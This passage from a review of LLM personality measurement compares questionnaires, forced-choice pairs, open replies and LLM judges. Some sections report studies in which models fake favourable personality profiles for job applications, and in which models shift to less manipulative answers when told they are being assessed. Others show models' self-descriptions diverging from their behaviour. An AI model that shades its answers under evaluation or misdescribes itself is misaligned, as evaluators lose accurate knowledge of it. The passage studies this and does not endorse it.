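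Okada and colleagues also matched statements using desirability ratings for an adult, which suits personas better than a model's default answers. For a chatbot, the two statements in a pair may differ greatly in desirability. "Am easy to satisfy" (6.63) and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" (6.65) have almost the same rating, but a chatbot that claims to go to parties is saying something false, while one that claims to be easy to satisfy only sounds modest. "Pay attention to details" (8.17) and "Enjoy thinking about things" (8.10) are also rated closely, but the first is a selling point for an assistant and the second may read as a claim to an inner life.

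With mismatched pairs like these, a model biased toward looking like a good assistant would tend to choose the conscientious statement over the sociable one. This would produce a profile of high conscientiousness and low extraversion, which is what Li and colleagues found when models ranked triplets with no persona. The profile may be accurate, but this design can't separate accuracy from a preference for statements that suit an assistant. A test of default answers would need new desirability ratings of how good each statement sounds when an AI model says it about itself.

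The matching also fits the instruction unusually well, because the raters judged general desirability and the faking instruction asked for a generally good impression. Two of the nine tested models had supplied the ratings, so they were tested on pairs matched by their own judgement. A respondent who wants to impress someone in particular has other priorities, and in people forced choice gives the least protection under those conditions.

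### Faking aimed at a job or a court

Research on hiring tests comes closer to that situation, because the chatbot has to satisfy a particular employer. Phillips and Robie (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper a job description and asked for ideal answers to two personality tests, one that was easy for people to fake and a forced-choice test that was harder. GPT-4 did better than 99.6% of students who had also tried to fake the easy test, and better than 91.8% of those who had tried to fake the forced-choice test.

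If the students' scores follow a normal distribution, the forced-choice test cut GPT-4's lead over the average student from about 2.7 standard deviations to about 1.4. GPT-4 still scored higher than nine students in ten. Because the students were faking too, these figures measure how well GPT-4 faked relative to people, not how far its answers moved from an honest baseline. They show that a model can still present itself very favourably on a forced-choice test when a job description indicates which trait to favour.

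Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment* reviews this study and a second one by Phillips and Robie. Hogrefe publishes personality tests, so it has a commercial interest in formats that resist faking. According to the review, chatbots had the most trouble with blocks of whole phrases, where the respondent marks one statement as most like them and another as least like them. They also did worse on traits that people discuss less often, such as integrity, and when the researchers reset the chatbot before each item. The last finding suggests that the models tailored their answers better when they could refer back to the job and the earlier items. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models find difficult.

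In a later study, however, ChatGPT didn't consistently outperform people at faking a personality assessment unless it was coached. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. The study was designed to test ways of detecting fakers, so it is evidence about how well a model can fake, not about which response format prevents faking.

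All of these experiments ask the model to help an applicant. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, instead told seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, that they were being assessed themselves. They measured Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy with TRAIT, the scenario test by Lee and colleagues in which the model picks one of several courses of action. The baseline prompt said that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts described either selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre or an evaluation for a court, and didn't ask the model to fake anything.

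Most models gave less manipulative and less self-important answers when the situation rewarded a good impression, and the reverse when it rewarded a bad one. The shifts were clearest for Machiavellianism and narcissism and less consistent for psychopathy. The job setting usually had a stronger effect than the court setting.

A closed choice between options therefore isn't enough to prevent socially desirable responding. Some of TRAIT's options are typical of a high scorer and others of a low scorer, and for a trait like psychopathy it is obvious which look better. Because its options aren't matched for desirability, TRAIT resembles the badly balanced tests that Cao and Drasgow found easier for people to fake.

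Popa and colleagues also found that explicit instructions to look bad moved the scores much further than the situation alone did. If the same holds for looking good, the explicit instruction that Okada and colleagues used is a tougher test of resistance to general self-flattery than most real prompts. It is a milder test of resistance to self-flattery on one trait, which a job advertisement can prompt and which their pairs were not matched to withstand.

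## Open-ended answers and how they compare with questionnaire scores

Ratings, matched pairs and scenario options limit a model to answers a researcher wrote in advance. Open-ended answers avoid the response biases that come with those options, but whoever scores the text has biases too. Researchers also use "open-ended" for quite different kinds of text.

### Text about the model and text for a user

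Some open questions ask for free self-description, such as "How would you describe your personality?" Others turn questionnaire items into questions and drop the scale, so that "I'm outgoing and sociable" might become "How do you act in a room full of strangers?" Both kinds ask the model to write about itself, which it usually doesn't do in ordinary use. There, it responds to a user's request for help, and a rater judges the manner of the reply.

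Zheng and colleagues' Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment (LMLPA, 2025) rewrites the Big Five Inventory as open questions, because models' ratings depend on the order of the options, and uses an AI rater to turn the written answers into trait scores. This solves the problem of option order, but the answers are still self-report. A model can describe itself as patient, thorough and curious as easily as it can give itself high ratings for those traits, so free self-description can be just as flattering.

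Asking a model to describe itself realistically may not make its answers much more accurate. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposite words, such as "cruel" and "kind". The prompt asked for typical behaviour instead of ideals. The closed-source models, including versions of GPT and Claude, were closest to fictional characters such as the android Data from *Star Trek*. Prama and colleagues argue that the models' tendency to invent facts undermines their claim to precision, and that their tendency to agree with users complicates their claim to kindness. The study used ratings, but an open-ended question with the same instruction would draw on the same self-image.

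*Open Character Training* (Maiya and colleagues, 2025) combines self-report with ordinary use. The model gets a user's message and two traits, chooses which trait to express, and replies without naming it. A judge then infers the choice from the reply. This method measures which trait a model prefers to display when told to display one, but it doesn't measure how much of that trait appears in replies without the instruction.

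### Scoring one short reply

To score ordinary replies, a researcher writes prompts that could bring out a trait, collects several replies to each, has raters score the replies with a rubric, and averages the ratings for each model. Contreras used a rubric of five statements about the reply, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement for verbosity is "The AI provided more information than what was asked for."

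One prompt asks how many litter boxes a person with two cats needs. Suppose a model replies: "Three. The usual rule is one per cat plus a spare. Keep them in separate rooms, scoop daily, and call a vet if either cat stops using them. Want help choosing a litter?" Three hypothetical raters might score it as follows.

| Rater | Wording shown | Answer | Verbosity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | More information than was asked for | 4 | 4 |
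| B | Only what was asked for | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| C | More information than was asked for | 5 | 5 |

The mean is 4.33 and the median is 4. Rater B saw a reversed statement, which protects against raters who tend to agree. Contreras assigned the two wordings at random.

Raters could apply the rubric differently. A strict reader would count everything after the rule as extra, while a cat owner might see separate rooms as part of a proper answer and give a 3. The reply also contains almost no evidence about some traits. A rater scoring it for neuroticism would have to guess, and the score would look the same as one based on evidence.

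Individual replies are therefore weak evidence, and human raters often disagree about them. In Contreras's study, agreement on individual replies ranged from .18 for responsiveness to .43 for guardedness, where 1 is perfect agreement. The averages for whole models were more dependable. Contreras estimated their reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves, correlating the two sets of averages across models, and correcting for the halved number of ratings. The estimates ranged from .31 to .62. These modest reliabilities limit how strongly any questionnaire could correlate with the ratings.

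### What an LLM judge gets right

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most studies use an LLM judge. How well it replaces them depends on the question. *FATE-5* (2026), which presents a method for giving a model a chosen Big Five profile, compares LLM and human judgments directly. Two copies of a model with different profiles talked for ten turns, and three LLM judges and 59 people were asked which speaker showed more of a trait. The comparison covered the FATE-5 method and four others.

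For models built on Llama 3 8B, the judges picked the right speaker 64% to 77% of the time and people did so 70% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For each method, the two percentages were within ten points of each other. The judges rated the conversations as less natural than people did, by 18 to 39 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but put the five methods in nearly the same order. Using such judges to rank the methods would therefore give roughly the right result, but reporting their naturalness scores would make the conversations look much worse than people found them.

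Length also influences judges. Contreras found that LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with the number of words in a model's replies, compared with .44 for people's ratings. The LLM judges rated mostly by length, while people seem to have considered whether the extra words were needed, which is closer to what the statement means.

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing it with other judges. This detects random error but not errors that all the judges share. Agreement can also be poor. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings correlated at .83 on how guarded a reply was but only .32 on how deferential it was.

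### Scoring by similarity to anchor sentences

Researchers can also score text without asking a language model for a rating. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested a method that uses an embedding model. The model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher writes an anchor text for each scale point. For satisfaction, the anchor for 4 begins "Pretty good. Things went smoothly for the most part". The method scores an answer by how similar its list is to each anchor's list.

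Raw similarities are nearly useless because they all lie close together. The method first stretches them to run from 0 to 1:

stretched similarity = (similarity − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

It then gives each scale point a weight proportional to e^(stretched similarity / τ), where the setting τ controls how strongly the closest anchor dominates. The rating is the weighted average of the scale points, rounded to a whole number. Here is an invented example with τ = 0.2.

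| Scale point | Similarity to its anchor | Stretched | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .78 | 0 | .00 |
| 2 | .80 | .25 | .02 |
| 3 | .84 | .75 | .21 |
| 4 | .86 | 1 | .73 |
| 5 | .81 | .38 | .03 |

The weighted average is 3.77, which rounds to 4. Without the stretching, the weights would all lie between .16 and .24, and the average would be 3.12, which rounds to 3.

Vera Pichardo tested the method on 69 written survey answers that people had rated. It matched the human rating exactly 67% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. Accuracy varied widely by topic, from 9 of 10 answers about satisfaction to 3 of 9 about importance. The wording of the anchors mattered more than any other setting. In a pilot with 17 answers, replacing stiff sentences such as "I am somewhat satisfied" with everyday ones raised exact matches by 29 percentage points.

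Language models did better than the similarity method when they rated the same 69 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was exactly right 87% of the time and GPT-4o 83%. The argument for the similarity method is that it is independent of the model that wrote the text, whereas in many studies the same model writes the text and then scores it. In another experiment with 345 cases, the errors of LLM ratings varied about a quarter as much as those of the similarity method and leaned in one direction. GPT-4o showed almost the same pattern when it rated text that Claude had written, so using a judge from another company wouldn't remove it. The lean is better evidence of bias than the narrow spread of errors, which Vera Pichardo treats as a distortion, because a more accurate rater's errors would also vary less.

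These tests used answers about topics such as satisfaction and trust, and the method may work less well for personality. "The experience was terrible" resembles an anchor sentence about a terrible experience, but a reply that calmly reorganises a user's chaotic week shows conscientiousness without resembling any sentence about being organised. The stretching also always gives one anchor a 0 and another a 1, so even a text unrelated to the trait gets a rating.

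### Early comparisons of closed and open answers

A model's ratings of itself can differ from the personality shown in its writing. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and also had them respond to short stories about everyday situations. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B scored the responses from 1 to 5. Mixtral 8x7B rated itself 2 on extraversion, but its response to a story scored 5.

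The test had only five stories for the five traits, so a gap of three points may depend on a single story. The two judges agreed closely, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of .86, but they read the same text and may have made the same mistakes. The paper suggests that open answers may reveal a model's underlying patterns better, partly because people give socially desirable answers on rating scales. In this example, however, the open answer got the more desirable score, and a model that tends to give socially desirable answers can also do so in a story.

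Lee and colleagues built the scenario test TRAIT by using GPT-4 and a database of everyday situations to expand 71 questionnaire items into 8,000 scenarios. When eight models from 2023 and 2024 could write freely, they refused 3.1% of TRAIT's Big Five scenarios, compared with 53.9% of the items in the Big Five Inventory. Reordering the options changed 33.5% of answers in TRAIT and 62.0% in the Big Five Inventory. Part of that difference is probably due to scoring, since a rating can change by one point, while a TRAIT answer changes only if the model switches between "high" and "low" options. Paraphrasing the questions changed about as many answers in both tests.

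TRAIT also showed how much a model's choices depend on the situation. It presents each description of a personality, such as preferring sociable hobbies, in five scenarios. For agreeableness, models split their choices 3–2 between high and low options for 51.9% of the descriptions and chose the same way all five times for 11.7%. Choosing at random would give 62.5% and 6.3%, so the models were only somewhat more consistent than chance. If a test of agreeableness uses only a few scenarios, the score will therefore depend mostly on which scenarios the researcher chose. Models were much more consistent for narcissism, choosing the same way all five times for 61.2% of descriptions.

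### Self-ratings and the replies of 25 models

When a model's questionnaire scores don't match its behaviour, the reason may be that the questionnaire asks about human traits. To rule this out, Contreras wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviour, consisting of 240 statements to rate and 60 scenarios. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered them in early 2026. Contreras then grouped statements whose ratings rose and fell together across models, which left 100 statements in five factors.

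For the behavioural measure, each model replied five times to each of 20 everyday prompts, giving 2,500 replies. The prompts ranged from when the Roman Empire fell to whether boiling an expensive steak is a good idea. A group of 151 people recruited online rated 300 of the replies on the rubric's five statements. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated all the replies except those from its own company's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

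| Factor | What a high score means | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and LLM judges | People and LLM judges | Self-ratings and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .53 | .59 | .26 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds its own judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | −.18 |
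| Boldness | Original and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .14 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 | .71 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

The last column corrects for unreliable measurement. If the questionnaire has reliability r₁ and the human ratings have reliability r₂, the highest expected correlation between them is √(r₁ × r₂). For verbosity this ceiling is .56, and .40 is 71% of it. The correction shows that noise in the human ratings can't explain the other four results. Guardedness is the clearest case. People rated it most reliably and agreed best with the judges about it, but the models' ratings of themselves had a slight negative correlation with people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than the average model, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average.

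Even the result for verbosity is uncertain. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to differ reliably from zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming this one would take about 50 models. Self-rated verbosity was also only weakly correlated with the length of the replies (r = .12). It was more strongly correlated with how often a model offered further help (r = .35), so the self-ratings may partly reflect how often models add unrequested extras.

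When Contreras used only the four prompts aimed at each factor, the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings rose from −.14 to .35 for guardedness and fell from .18 to −.42 for responsiveness. These figures are based on six to nine ratings per model, and the responsiveness ratings had no measurable reliability on those prompts. Neither change means much by itself, but they do show how much a score from open text can change with the prompts.

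### A problem in the scoring key

Contreras concludes that the gap is a property of models' self-reports, because the items are no longer based on human traits. The list of retained items suggests another possible cause: the scoring key counts every statement within a factor in the same direction, whatever the statement means. Higher ratings always raise the scores for guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and lower ratings always raise those for responsiveness and deference. For example, agreeing with "I state things plainly without qualifying language" raises boldness, and so does agreeing with a statement about adding reminders that situations differ.

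This comes from aligning the items by their loadings instead of their meaning. Each factor score is the average raw rating on its items, or 6 minus that average, so it includes the full effect of any habit of answering high or low. Some of the correlations between factors look like the result of such a habit. Responsiveness correlates at −.63 with boldness and .43 with deference, and deference correlates at −.64 with guardedness, all in the direction a general habit would produce. But the other seven correlations are .28 or weaker, so a single habit affecting all the items can't fully explain the pattern.

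A habit of choosing high numbers may also lower the scales' correlation with behaviour, since there is no reason to expect a model with that habit to write more guarded replies. The correlation of .09 is therefore a fair estimate of how well this questionnaire predicts behaviour, but weaker evidence that no self-report could do better.

This flaw probably doesn't explain the mismatch between ratings and scenarios (r = −.07). That comparison used the 12 kinds of behaviour the items were written for. Each had 20 statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with options in random order, so habits of answering high or choosing a certain position should mostly cancel out. Five scenarios per behaviour may be too few, given how much TRAIT's results varied between scenarios.

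### When judges agree with the model and people don't

Models' self-rated responsiveness correlated at .53 with LLM judges' ratings but at .18 with people's ratings. A researcher using only the LLM judges would have concluded that models describe this trait fairly accurately. Neither agreement among the judges nor the rule against judging models from their own company would have revealed this discrepancy.

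Judges tend to reward length and formatting, but these don't seem to explain why their ratings agree with models' self-ratings. When Contreras controlled for the number of words, the amount of formatting and the number of exclamation marks, the correlation rose to .67. Contreras suggests that training may instead have given judges and tested models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Models would then describe themselves by that standard, and judges would recognise it in their replies even where human readers did not.

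The evidence for a shared bias is suggestive at best. The two correlations, .53 and .18, differ at p = .042, but this is a single test without correction for the other factors. Contreras also checked whether one common quality could explain all three sets of scores. If it did, the correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The result was stronger in an earlier version of the paper, before Contreras corrected a scoring error.

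Whatever the cause, an LLM judge's score for an abstract quality such as responsiveness needs checking against human ratings of the same texts. A model's self-description and another model's judgement can agree because the two models had common training.

### Measuring which reply a model would give

Another way to avoid rater errors is to fix the replies in advance and measure how likely the model is to produce each one. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* did this with eight open-weight models, using a dataset of 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, advice columns and forums, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people filled in personality and values questionnaires and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable if people who scored high on agreeableness tended to identify with it.

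A model's score for a trait is the average log-probability it gives to replies that express the trait. The researchers ranked the five traits within each model by this score and compared the ranking with those from two versions of the Big Five Inventory, with 44 and 10 items. The two questionnaire rankings correlated with each other at .77 on average, but the reply-based ranking correlated with them at only .26 and .11. For values such as benevolence and power, the correlations were .74 between questionnaires and about .30 between questionnaires and replies.

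A ranking of five traits is a crude measure, and the correlations for individual models ranged from −.80 to .90. Long replies are also less probable than short ones because each added word lowers the probability of the whole reply, but the gap remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with probabilities per token. In people, by contrast, questionnaire scores predicted which replies a person identified with, so the dataset and the questionnaires measure related things.

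The researchers also tested why questionnaires give such consistent profiles. Models could usually tell which trait an item from the 44-item inventory measured, with an average accuracy score (F1) of .83 out of 1, but they scored only .09 on the replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to hide the trait. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewrite and 24% after it. Much of the consistency that researchers take as a sign of personality seems to depend on the model recognising which trait an item measures.

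In the replies, the trait explained no more variation than chance would. Human ratings of the same replies also had little structure, which makes this result less damning. For values, the category explained only 8.4% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 2.3% by chance. Replies to real questions express several traits at once, so no measure based on them will look as orderly as a questionnaire.

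When the researchers told models to answer as, say, an older or a left-wing person, the models' values on the longer questionnaire shifted in roughly the same direction as real differences between such groups, with an average similarity of .60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The probabilities of the replies also shifted, but their average similarity to the human differences was −.03. Okada and colleagues recovered personas well with ratings and pairs, but this result may therefore not extend to what the same personas would write to a user. Their personas stated the trait levels outright, though, so the model had much less to infer than it would from a word about age or politics.

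The researchers acknowledge that the fixed replies aren't free text. The replies were plausible, though. When each model wrote ten replies of its own to a question, the most probable of the five fixed replies typically ranked fourth in probability among the 15. But a model's usual reply may contain something that none of the five captures.

### Models with a known personality

Researchers who give a model a trait on purpose can check which format detects it. *FATE-5* compared several ways of giving Llama 3 8B a trait, and some produced one that showed in conversation but hardly at all in a questionnaire.

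The clearest gap between open-ended answers and questionnaire scores comes from activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. People could tell which of two steered speakers had more of a trait 78.5% of the time. The researchers also raised the intended level of one trait step by step and gave the model questionnaires. The correlation between intended and measured levels was .15 when the model had to answer with a single digit and .45 when it could answer more conversationally. Someone relying on a questionnaire would have concluded that steering had little effect. But steering also badly damaged the text, which people rated 20 out of 100 for naturalness, so the questionnaire may have failed because the model could no longer answer questions properly.

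Stating the trait levels in the prompt worked in both settings. People identified the right speaker 73.3% of the time, and the questionnaire correlations were .78 and .93. According to Contreras's review, earlier work by Serapio-García and colleagues also found that personas assigned in a prompt changed a model's writing in the expected direction. The gap between self-report and behaviour thus seems smaller when the prompt names the traits than when a model answers as itself.

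Training can also create a link between questionnaire answers and open-ended behaviour. The *FATE-5* method trains a small network that turns a personality profile into input for the model, partly on dialogue and partly on questionnaire answers that match the profile. Without the questionnaire answers, LLM judges could no longer tell which speaker had more of the trait (they were right 51.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%). Learning to answer a questionnaire consistently evidently helped the model express the trait in conversation. That result comes from one model and 100 dialogues, and both kinds of training passed through the same small network, so it doesn't show that ordinary models connect their self-descriptions to their behaviour.

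### Putting the three formats side by side

Contreras collected self-ratings, closed choices and open replies from the same 25 models, which is close to a comparison of all three formats. But the closed choices were between courses of action in scenarios, scored from 1 to 4 for how much of a trait they showed, whereas Okada and colleagues used self-descriptions matched for desirability. Contreras also compared only the self-ratings with behaviour. The released data include the scenario answers, so anyone can check whether they predict the human ratings of the open replies better than the self-ratings do.

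A full comparison would add forced-choice pairs for the same behaviours, matched on how desirable each behaviour is in a chatbot. It would use more than four prompts per trait and more models, since 25 are too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. People would also need to rate at least some of the replies. Otherwise one format might come out ahead only because its built-in assumptions about a good assistant are closest to the judge's.

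Open-ended replies are the natural standard for judging questionnaire scores because they are what users see, but they are a standard only for the situations in which the researcher collected them. Someone who wants to know how guarded a model is with medical questions will learn more from 50 replies to medical questions than from a general guardedness score, whichever format produced it.
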